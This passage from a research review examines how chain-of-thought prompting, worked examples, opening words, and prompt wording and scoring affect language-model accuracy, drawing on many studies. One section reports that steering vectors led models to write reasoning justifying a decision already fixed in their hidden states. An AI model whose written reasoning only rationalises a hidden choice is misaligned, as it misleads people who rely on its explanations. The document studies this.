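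Researchers need the correct answer to build these directions, because it determines which states count as successful. On a question with two possible answers, this may give the answer away. If the right answer is "True", the successful states are those after which the model said "True", and their average may encode little else. On simple logical expressions, for example, Llama scored 96% with the average of the successful states and 7% with the average of the unsuccessful ones. Arithmetic offers stronger evidence because the answer can be any number. On GSM8K, the model still wrote steps, but it used 39 tokens instead of 179 and scored 86%, about the same as with a full chain.

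Averaging the directions over all the questions in a task produced no overall gain, so Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that each direction is specific to its question. Two arithmetic tasks, where the model has to write steps to do well, were exceptions. The shared direction raised Llama's accuracy from 9% to 32% on GSM8K and from 0% to 48% on expressions with several operations, and Qwen improved by similar amounts. If the shared direction made the model write steps, that would explain these gains, since it would work for any question. But it can't be the whole explanation, because each question's own direction did much better.

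The follow-up also doesn't offer a way to do without the chain. The researchers trained a program to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, and accuracy did not change. Their results show that a small change inside the model can lead to a right answer, but finding that change required a full chain, many patches and an answer key. The results give only limited support to the idea that failed chains usually contain a finished solution that a better template could bring out.

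### How a prompt changes what is inside

One objection to the selector theory is that a prompt can change the hidden state as well as the text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes experiments that support this objection. When researchers asked Claude to copy a sentence about a painting while silently computing 3² − 2, they found "nine" in its hidden states and then, in later layers, "seven". When they asked it to think about citrus fruits instead, they found "orange". Claude's output was the copied sentence in both cases, so the change in prompt had changed what the model computed but not what it wrote.

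The method behind these readings appears in the full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It looks for patterns in a hidden state that make the model more likely to write a given word, either immediately or later on. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

which measures how a small change in the hidden state h at layer ℓ and position t affects the last layer at the same or any later position t′. They average over positions and a thousand prompts to find what the model is generally disposed to say, and not just what one passage leads it to say. The model's usual output stage then turns the result into a ranked list of words. The method misses concepts that don't correspond to a single token, so it gives an incomplete picture of what the model could put into words.

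According to Anthropic, the patterns it finds cover only a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Without them, Claude could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The information available for a written step may therefore be a small and changing part of the hidden state, which is another reason not to treat that state as a fixed list of bits.

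One of the experiments does resemble selection. Researchers gave Claude four prompts about France and replaced the internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China". The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. All four used the same internal content, and the prompt determined which fact about China Claude wrote. But the experiment tested short, one-step recall and didn't vary the instructions for a chain of thought.

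Some prompts appear to draw on different representations of the same fact. After researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", Claude said that a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Explaining which information a prompt extracts would also require identifying which of these representations the model uses.

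Some of what a model writes may only explain a choice that its hidden states already favour. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether two small reasoning models would call an external tool, such as a search function, or reply without one. Linear probes predicted the decision before the models wrote any reasoning, with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then added a vector that favoured or discouraged calling a tool. At the highest strength, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the change. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

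The written reasoning often supported the changed decision. A user asked one model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available adjusted the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. With the added vector, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. This doesn't prove that the decision was final before the model started writing, because the intervention continued while it wrote. Choosing whether to use a tool also differs from long multiplication, because the model can choose without working through a long series of intermediate results. A chain of thought may therefore be essential for the multiplication but mostly an explanation of the tool choice.

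### The missing comparison between templates

There appears to be no published experiment that compares step templates and measures which internal contents each one brings into the text. Existing methods cover parts of the problem. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, estimate how much each written step contributes to predicting the correct answer Y. If X_j is the model's reasoning up to step j, the contribution is

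E[log p(Y | X_j)] − E[log p(Y | X_{j−1})]

where E stands for the average over many problems. They train a second model to estimate these probabilities from the text. If a step raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 40%, for instance, it contributes two bits. This could rank the steps that different templates produce, but it would show only what the text reveals to another model, and not what the first model computed and left out.

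*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) compares how much a model's hidden states change from step to step with thinking mode on and off, and finds that the difference depends on the task. The amount of change doesn't identify what the states contain or which parts of that content the model writes down.

Brauer and colleagues compared how a model processed 500 sets of equations under three conditions: no filler, 25 dots, and written steps. Without filler, the logit lens showed the intermediate values appearing in order through the layers at the answer position. With dots, they appeared in the same order, spread over the dots. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. If this pattern is general, a model may often write down a result it has only just computed, whereas under the selector theory it chooses among results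 that are already there. The researchers caution that the comparison is a visual summary of one task, and the logit lens can miss values that a model stores in some other form.

The parity task would allow a more direct test on an open-weight model. Researchers could give the model the same lists with two templates, one where it writes a running count and one where it writes yes or no for each letter, and use probes to look for the count after every letter. If the selector theory is right, the count is present in both cases but appears in the text in only one. If the count is missing when the model writes yes or no, the template has changed the computation. Transplanting the count between the two runs would then show whether the model uses it.

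## How much accuracy changes when a model is asked to reason

Most research on prompting only compares final scores with and without a request for reasoning steps. These comparisons can't show what information the steps carried, but they cover far more tasks and models than experiments on hidden states do. They also show how much less asking for steps helps now that many models reason by default.

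### Gains in mathematics and logic, little elsewhere

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought prompting and direct answering from 110 papers at three conferences. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as finding the shortest path through a network, 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In all other categories combined, accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

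They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. Generic prompting raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a benchmark of harder competition problems. It made almost no difference on questions about common sense, language understanding or reading comprehension. Of 182 comparisons on datasets that weren't mainly mathematical or symbolic, 59 showed a statistically significant gain, and 26 of those were on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, or on its harder version.

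The gains on MMLU were also mostly mathematical. As much as 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Counting responses means that this test partly selects questions where the model did a calculation. The equals sign is a good marker of where writing out steps helped, but a user can't always apply it in advance because it may appear only in the response.

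Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out why writing out steps helps. A model first turned each problem into a short program or a set of logical formulas. It then either answered at once, worked through the plan in text, or passed the plan to software to run. The plan alone usually accounted for only a small part of the gain over direct answering. Models did much better when they worked through the plan, and in most cases better still when the software ran it.

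A plan for the library question would name the subtraction, multiplication and addition but not give the results, 29 and 36. Writing the plan settles which algorithm to use, but the model still has to compute every value internally. The result therefore agrees with the puzzle experiments, where models that had the right procedure still had trouble carrying it out.

### How strict the comparison is

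A measured gain also depends on whether the direct-answer condition prevents reasoning. Sprague and colleagues checked that the answers came early in the output. Newer models are harder to keep from reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with their reasoning mode off or at its minimum. They used another model to judge whether the visible text contained a step of inference. Such steps appeared in 5% of responses to yes-or-no questions, 46% of responses to multiple-choice questions, and 99.7% of responses to open questions from GSM8K and MATH. When told to answer without any reasoning, the models still wrote such steps in 62% of responses to the open questions.

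For four open-weight models, the researchers also tried a stricter method. They wrote the start of the model's response, "The answer is" followed by an open answer box, and scored whatever the model put in the box first. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Type of question | Reasoning mode off | Told to answer without reasoning | Answer begun for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
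| Yes or no | 83.9 | 83.9 | 74.7 |
| Multiple choice | 77.7 | 72.7 | 59.9 |
| Open mathematics | 83.8 | 71.6 | 32.8 |

In mathematics, preventing reasoning seems to lower accuracy by 12 or 51 points, depending on the method. The larger figure is also imperfect, because the scoring ignored later corrections and counted an empty or unreadable answer box as wrong. Such boxes made up 6.9% of the yes-or-no responses, enough to explain much of the loss there, but only 5.7% of the mathematics responses, too few to explain most of the 51-point loss.

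The form of the question matters as well as the subject. Lei and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and rewrote them in two ways. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B got 77.8% right in the original form, 78.9% when it had to accept or reject a proposed answer, and 52.6% when it had to produce the number. Guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, so the first two scores don't show equal ability. Many of the datasets on which writing out steps added little in the 2024 tests are multiple choice, which may explain part of the difference between subjects. It can't explain the whole difference, because Sprague and colleagues also found no overall gain on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts and have short free-form answers.

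Asking a model to reason step by step adds little accuracy when it already does so by default. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) compares prompts that prohibit reasoning, leave it to the model, or request it, using diffusion language models, which can fill in a response in a flexible order. On 247 GSM8K questions, accuracy was 45.7% when the prompt prohibited reasoning and 77.7% when it specified only how to present the final answer. Adding "let's think step by step" to the second prompt lowered accuracy to 72.9%. When the model had to fill in the text in successive blocks, the same phrase raised accuracy slightly, from 84.2% to 85.4%. The phrase had little effect because most responses contained reasoning without it (96.4% in a check on almost the same questions).

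An unreliable baseline can change whether reasoning appears to help or hurt. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) had models predict which research ideas would succeed. Telling Llama 3.1 to reason first lowered its accuracy from 30.0% to 27.4%, while Qwen3's trained reasoning mode raised its accuracy by about five points. But on a second test set, Llama 3.1 scored 12.8% without reasoning and 36.3% with it. A score as low as 12.8% on a comparison of ideas suggests that many direct answers were unreadable, which would exaggerate the benefit of reasoning.

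### Reasoning without a request

A model may be able to reason about a question even if its usual response is a bare answer. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, tested this with base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Their prompt contained only the question and a marker for the answer. The usual method of generating a response picks the most likely token at every step. They instead started one response from each of the ten most likely first tokens, then picked the most likely token at every later step.

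In one question, Kylar wants to buy 16 glasses. A glass costs $5, but every second glass costs 60% of that. The most likely response from Google's PaLM-2 Large was "$60.00". The tenth began with "We", worked through the discount, and reached the correct answer, $64.

To choose among the ten responses without knowing the correct answer, Wang and Zhou measured how confident the model was in each final answer:

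Δ = average over the answer's tokens of (p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely token at that point. For Kylar's glasses, Δ was 0.029 for the bare answer and 0.994 for the one with steps. In a check of 100 GSM8K questions, the most confident of the ten responses contained a chain of thought 88% of the time. The table compares this method with others on the full GSM8K test, in per cent.

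| Method | Mistral 7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token throughout | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Majority vote over ten random responses | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| Ten first tokens, most confident answer | 25.1 | 63.2 |
| Generic prompting, one response | 17.5 | 75.1 |
| Generic prompting, majority vote over ten | 39.4 | 85.3 |
| Generic prompting, ten first tokens, vote weighted by confidence | 48.4 | 87.0 |

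These models could produce useful steps without being asked, so a request to reason must work partly by making such a response more likely than a bare answer. The request does more than that for at least PaLM-2, where a single response to a generic prompt beat the best of ten responses without one. The request stays in the prompt throughout the response, so it can influence later steps as well as the opening.

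The method also has limits that bear on the selector theory. On a task that asks whether a coin is heads up after some possible flips, it raised PaLM-2's accuracy from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four. The model wrote steps but lost track of which side was up. Wang and Zhou found correct chains mostly on problems that needed only one or two such steps. On Web of Lies, a puzzle about who is telling the truth, worked examples helped by showing the model how to record the state at each step. A bare request can bring out a way of reasoning the model already has, while examples can supply a template it wouldn't have used.

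### Two tokens and a learned habit

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that starting every response with the same opening can raise a base model's accuracy. They listed 20 likely openings for each model, sampled 16 answers per opening on 30 training problems, and kept the opening whose answers agreed most often. For Olmo-3-7B, this was a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay". It raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, from 42% to 78%. A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright" and a comma raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

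Reinforcement learning seems to produce much of its gain in the same way. It raised the probability of Olmo's opening from 14% to 65%, and after the first two tokens the trained and untrained models made similar predictions when given the same text. The opening also lengthened Olmo's responses from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700. But some other openings produced responses about twice that long and scored below the ordinary base model, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement.

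Opening with "Okay" affects accuracy because of training, not because the word specifies what to write at each step. It began 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the last part of Olmo's training data. The researchers tested this explanation by replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeating a shortened version of the training. When answers opened with "Chicken", accuracy on MATH-500 was 37.2% after training on the altered data and 2.4% after training on the original data.

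They also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the data. After that, the prompt "Think duck duck goose" scored 17%, up from 6%, while "Think step by step" scored 15%. All these scores are low, partly because the training was short, and a difference of a few points between phrases may not carry over to a fully trained model. Even so, the experiment shows that a phrase can bring out reasoning without describing any procedure. Under the selector theory, the model would get its step template from the kind of document it associates with the phrase.

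Wang, Dravid and colleagues found no such cues for Llama 3.1 8B. In Olmo, the effect of "Okay" depended on where it was inserted. Olmo scored 38% without the word in that test, 69–71% with it at the start of the first or second paragraph, and 23–30% with it at the start of any of the next four.

### When worked examples add nothing

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested how adding worked examples to a prompt affects newer models, including Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment compares that request alone with the same request plus examples.

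After the researchers corrected a scoring error, asking a model to reason without examples did as well as or better than asking with eight examples in most comparisons on GSM8K and MATH. Before the correction, examples appeared to help on GSM8K because the scoring software misread many answers in the format the prompt had asked for. Seven ways of choosing the examples made no consistent difference. Examples written by stronger models did better than the standard ones and occasionally beat asking without examples.

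The strong models seemed to make little use of the examples. In most settings, replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX" did not significantly reduce accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes did slightly better with the damaged text. Older and weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, improved with intact examples.

Worked examples can improve accuracy on some kinds of question and reduce it on others. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), giving a small Tamil model three worked examples raised its score on arithmetic word problems from 3 to 11 out of 12. Its total across all 40 questions rose only from 14 to 17, because its score on the other 28 fell from 11 to 6. These figures are rough because there were so few questions, but they suggest that the model learned a way of doing arithmetic that didn't transfer to logic or ordering.

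GSM8K and MATH contain familiar kinds of problems, for which strong models already have suitable steps. On less familiar tasks, an example in the prompt can still supply a method. In Blocksworld, examples of the universal method helped GPT-4 far more than "let's think step by step" did.

### Examples that lower the scores of reasoning models

Examples in the prompt can make reasoning models less accurate. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested three Qwen3 models and two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 in *From Harm to Help*. For each question, they added similar problems from a collection of 114,000 to the prompt, with full reasoning and solutions. These examples were better than most users could write, and the two models that imitated DeepSeek-R1 had been trained on the same style of reasoning.

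Adding examples to the prompt lowered every model's accuracy on both benchmarks. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16% and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, one example lowered it by 1–5% and three by 4–8%.

The researchers identify two causes. A model may treat a similar problem as identical to the example and copy the example's steps, or it may fail to adapt the method. In one AIME problem, people sit in a row of 16 chairs and nobody may have neighbours on both sides. The example listed pairs of adjacent seats to forbid them. The model concluded that no two people could sit side by side, which is much stricter than the problem's actual rule.

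The paper's illustration of copying is less convincing. The question is about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The example split the same digits into two groups with sums near 18, and the model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. This conclusion is correct, though the paper treats it as a mistake and the model may have copied the idea. The digits total 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The difference must be even because the total is even, and it can't be 22 because one group would then add up to 7, while four different digits add up to at least 10.

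The simplest remedy was to remove the examples once the model had written its reasoning, and have it answer from the question and that reasoning alone. This worked better than keeping the examples, but not as well as using none. In the full method, Insight-to-Solve, the model first compares the example question with the new one and notes which techniques should transfer. It then reasons about the new question using only those notes. An extended version also lets the model revise its reasoning before answering.

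With the extended version, the smaller of the two imitators scored 12.0 points higher on AIME and 4.8 higher on GPQA than without examples. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, rose from 34% to 48% on AIME with the basic version. OpenAI's o1-mini gained 2.7 points, less than one question on a 30-question test. The method calls the model several times, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation. The researchers report that it also beat other ways of spending more computation, which suggests that the examples helped once the model could no longer copy them.

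### How the first word changes the length

A reasoning model's first word can affect how long it reasons, much as an opening changes what a base model does. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Their chains of thought were longer when they began with "Okay" or "Alright" than when they began with "To" or "First". The difference remained when the researchers forced each opening on the same questions, so question difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

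An opening might work by changing the sentences that follow it. To test this, Liu and colleagues took the first 200 tokens of chains that began with "Okay" or "Alright", replaced only the first token, and let the model continue. The table shows how much more the model wrote on average on GSM8K and how often its answers were correct.

| Model | Original opening | Changed to "To" | Changed to "First" |
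|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 1,461 tokens, 88.6% | 419 tokens, 86.3% | 525 tokens, 86.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 1,019 tokens, 94.8% | 483 tokens, 93.7% | 347 tokens, 94.5% |
| Llama 8B | 1,348 tokens, 89.0% | 683 tokens, 86.6% | 666 tokens, 85.9% |

Changing one word cut the remaining text by about half or more, even though the next 199 tokens stayed the same. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 to 3.1 points, which means much of the omitted text wasn't necessary for the answer. The reverse change, from a short opening to a long one, lengthened the reasoning and changed accuracy by −0.4 to +3.3 points.

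The effect came mainly from a small number of positions in the text. When Liu and colleagues compared the model's predictions under two openings, the 10% of positions with the largest differences accounted for 69–82% of the total difference. Preventing the most sensitive positions from attending to the first word reduced the gap in length by 51–96%. The selector theory does not account for a first word that contains no information about the problem but still influences the model hundreds of tokens later.

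Asking a model to reason more or less may have little effect on accuracy once it has been trained to reason. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested a model at three stages of training to reason about chemical reactions. On 5,000 reactions with eight attempts each, prompts to commit to an answer, consider alternatives or think more never improved accuracy and lowered it by at most 1.03 points. At the first stage, the losses from the "commit" and "think more" prompts came from unreadable answers rather than worse chemistry.

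### What OpenAI tells developers

OpenAI's advice has moved in the same direction. For o3, o4-mini and its other early reasoning models, OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* tells developers to avoid chain-of-thought prompts because the models already reason internally. It warns that "think step by step" may not help and can sometimes do harm. It also recommends trying a prompt without examples first and adding them only for more complex requirements. The guide gives no measurements to support this advice.

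OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* also advises developers against giving step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters. It recommends describing the desired result, the constraints and the criteria for success. OpenAI says older models needed detailed procedures to stay on track, but with GPT-5.5 those procedures can add noise or rule out better approaches.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends shorter prompts. In the company's internal tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts (the standing instructions an application gives a model) raised scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced token use by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. OpenAI warns that results will vary. It recommends trimming repeated instructions, examples and tool descriptions together, so the figures don't show the effect of removing only a list of steps. The guide also says there is no need to ask the model to "think harder" in "pro" mode.

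By GPT-6.2, developers controlled how much the model reasons mainly through a setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* recommends starting at medium effort, and tells developers who had been using "none" or "minimal" to choose "low" instead. Its sample prompts cover writing style, code, visual design and finishing the task. Some still guide the process, for example by asking the model to check that it has covered every part of a request, but none tells it what to write down while solving a problem.

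*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark from outside the company in which models plan experiments to decide between possible mechanisms, partly supports this. When nine models were given an explicit four-step procedure, their accuracy changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 points. Every confidence interval included zero, but the intervals are too wide to rule out an effect. According to the paper, explicit predictions can also raise the written reasoning's score without leading to a better experiment.

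Giving a model a procedure can still help when the steps are hard to carry out, as the digit-by-digit method did when DeepSeek R1 added long numbers. OpenAI's exception for tasks where the path matters could cover such cases, but developers would have to test to find them.

### Base models still respond to examples

Base models remain much more sensitive to examples. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an open-weights model, found that the quality and length of worked examples could substantially change scores on reasoning benchmarks. On MATH-500, examples with longer reasoning generally improved performance, though the effect differed between models.

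The report tests several base models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with one worked example and with none. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt.

| Base model | One example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 50.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 50.4 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.1 | Close to zero |

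With an example in the prompt, the first three models score about the same. Without one, their scores differ by up to 26 points, and DeepSeek's model solves almost nothing. The two columns also differ in how randomly the software chose each token, so the example may not account for the whole change. AliceAI's last stage of training included long reasoning examples, which could explain why it did better without an example in the prompt.

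Yandex also found that examples in the prompt can limit how long a base model reasons on harder problems. For these problems, it gives no examples and counts a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Its model solved 96.7% of AIME 2026 problems within 32 attempts, so it could produce the necessary reasoning without examples, though not necessarily on a typical attempt.

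## How much wording and format change the score

Two prompts for the same task can produce different scores even if they differ only in small details, such as "Answer:" versus "ANSWER -" or numbered versus lettered options. Prompt sensitivity is how much measured accuracy changes when the wording or layout changes but the task stays the same. It affects every comparison between prompts, because a 10-point gain from asking for reasoning steps is hard to interpret if moving a colon can also shift the score by 10 points.

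### Measuring sensitivity

The simplest measure is the range, or spread. Researchers run the same questions with several templates and subtract the lowest accuracy from the highest. The range depends only on the two extremes, and adding more templates can widen it but never narrow it. The standard deviation uses every score. If eleven templates score 80% and a twelfth scores 60%, the range is 20 points but the standard deviation is less than 6.

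Both measures describe averages, which can hide changes in individual answers. Two templates that each score 80% have a range of zero, yet they could disagree on as many as 40% of the questions. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) therefore uses a score for each question, which it credits to Zhuo and colleagues (2024). The score is the share of template pairs in which one template leads to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. Twelve templates form 66 pairs, so a question that the model gets right with k of them scores

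k(12 − k) / 66

This comes to 0.17 if one template fails and 0.55 if half of them do. Averaging over all questions gives the model's sensitivity.

Researchers who want to know which model is best can instead check whether the ranking of models stays the same. Spearman's rank correlation between two templates is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

where K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks under the two templates. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. With only four models, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.8, even if their scores differ by a fraction of a point.

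### FormatSpread and the 76-point spread

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduces FormatSpread, a program that looks for the best and worst prompt layouts. It treats a layout as a series of fields, such as "Passage:" followed by a text and "Answer:" followed by a blank. Hand-written rules vary the capitalization, the punctuation after each label, the spacing between fields and how options are numbered. The words stay the same, so every layout has the same meaning.

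Testing every layout on every question would take a lot of compute, so FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling to choose which layouts to test. It uses half its evaluations to look for the best layout and half to look for the worst. In each round, it draws a plausible accuracy for each layout from a probability distribution based on the right and wrong answers so far. It then tests the layout with the highest draw, or the lowest when looking for the worst, on another batch of questions. This concentrates the testing on layouts that could still turn out to be the best or worst.

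Sclar and colleagues tried ten layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five worked examples in every prompt. The median spread in scores across layouts was 7.5 points. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points for every Llama 2 model and number of examples. The largest spread was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 layouts, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning didn't remove the effect.

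Layout could also change which model looked better. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least two points with one layout, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least two points with a different layout. A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models agreed on the best template for only about 30% of datasets. Chance often decides which template comes first when several are nearly tied, so low agreement doesn't prove that each model needs its own wording.

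The 76-point figure is a poor guide to current models. It is about ten times the median and comes from a 2023 model without instruction tuning. Sclar and colleagues also computed most scores by comparing the probabilities a model gave to the permitted answers, rather than reading what it wrote.

### When the scoring creates the spread

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested whether the scoring method caused much of the reported prompt sensitivity. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates that GPT-4o paraphrased from the original prompts, then compared two scoring methods. The rigid method compared the probabilities of the options for multiple-choice questions and used software to extract an answer for open questions. In the second method, Gemini 2.0 Flash read each reply and judged whether it matched the correct answer.

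On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points. Rankings also became more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates for the four open-weight models.

| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | Model as judge |
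|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With a correlation of 0.50, the order of the models still changed a good deal on GPQA, though small differences in accuracy could have caused this. On MATH, where all seven models were tested, both methods gave a correlation of 0.96. The extraction software recognised equivalent mathematical expressions, so careful extraction can work as well as a judge.

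On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the two methods differ in strictness and in whether the model can write a reply. The judge reads a full reply, while comparing probabilities allows none. Some replies probably included reasoning, since Hua and colleagues told the GPQA judge to ignore explanations. Part of the improvement may therefore come from letting the models write full replies.

The rule used to extract answers can change the score even when the replies stay the same. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) applied three extraction rules to 1,319 GSM8K replies from Qwen3-8B. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.4%, and taking the number after a special marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule that looked for phrases such as "the answer is" gave 54.6%, because it sometimes picked up an intermediate result. A limit on reply length can distort scores just as badly. The same model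 scored 51.6% with a limit of 256 tokens and 93.2% with a limit of 1,024, so a tight limit puts prompts that encourage longer steps at a disadvantage.

Scorers also differ in what they do when they can't find an answer. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) studied benchmarks for models that read images. One model, asked whether an industrial part was defective, replied, "The object is a nail." The official scorer picked the option spelled most like the reply, which was "Yes", and marked it correct. On one set of stored replies, Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% under this rule and 44.4% when unreadable answers counted as wrong. For the three models that replied with clear option letters, both rules gave the same scores.

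Even when a model gives a readable answer every time, its score can depend on how the scorer extracts that answer. One such reasoning model's score moved by 9.5 points depending on which matching letter in its reasoning the scorer kept.

Prompts that ask for a chain of thought are especially vulnerable to scoring errors. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five small models on ARC-Challenge with a scorer that read only the first character of each reply. Accuracy averaged 79.6% with four ordinary prompts and 14.2% with a prompt that asked for reasoning, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because the scorer rejected replies that began with words such as "Let" or "The". Accuracy with the reasoning prompt rose to 75.5% when the researchers searched the same replies for a stated final answer, and to 80.8% when they had each model add a single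 letter after its reasoning. Asking for reasoning therefore made little difference to accuracy on these questions.

### Stable averages, changing answers

Even with better scoring, individual answers still vary between templates. Hua and colleagues had people mark the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, one reply for each of the 12 templates. They found that 73% of the questions received the same mark under every template. The figure was 86% for ARC-Challenge, 68% for MATH and 52% for GPQA. More than a quarter of the questions therefore had at least one right and one wrong answer, though the researchers take the result as evidence that templates have little effect.

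Averages can stay steady because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. If 14% of the questions on a 1,200-question test came out right or wrong at random with each template, the standard deviation of the overall score would still be only about half a point, similar to the standard deviation Hua and colleagues found for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge. Someone who asks a single question doesn't benefit from this averaging.

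In *CombEval*, Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in newer models. Their program generates counting problems in stiff, standardised wording and uses a solver to calculate the answers. One problem is to count the sequences of four that can be drawn from 14 labelled elements and contain e8 immediately followed by e10 (the answer is 396). They rewrote problems in more natural language, checked that the underlying problem was the same, and tested four models on 300 pairs. The last column below, calculated from the other three, gives the percentage of problems that a model got right in one wording but not the other.

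| Model | Standard wording | Rewritten | Both correct | Only one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.4 | 79.6 | 72.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 74.2 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.4 | 89.3 | 84.3 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.6 | 94.6 | 91.8 | 3.5 |

Rewriting changed average accuracy by no more than two points, but it changed whether DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on about one problem in seven. GPT-5.5 was much more consistent. Wording may not have caused all of these changes, because a commercial model can give different replies to the same prompt even at its least random setting. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports that GPT-4o mini's baseline score on a set of hard mathematics problems varied by up to about six points between runs. Separating the effect of wording from this variation would take several runs of each version.

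### Template sensitivity in reasoning models

Reasoning models seem to be less affected by wording when the scorer can read their answers. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The first prompt only asked for the answer. The second described the model as an expert instructor and told it to identify premises and conclusions and then eliminate each wrong option. The third told it to reply with only a letter. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four of the models.

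| Model | Plain question | Expert role and method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 |

GPT-5 had almost no room to improve. The two smaller models did, but the prescribed method didn't reliably help them. Asking for only a letter didn't lower accuracy because the models had already reasoned before they wrote the visible reply. Ku could turn off that reasoning for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and doing so lowered accuracy by up to eight points.

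Ku also tested whether the data could rule out a wording effect of two points or more. They could for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, but not for the two small models, whose answers varied more. Such variation can easily make a short test misleading. On 77 questions, the 8B model scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% with the three prompts, a statistically significant difference that disappeared on the larger set.

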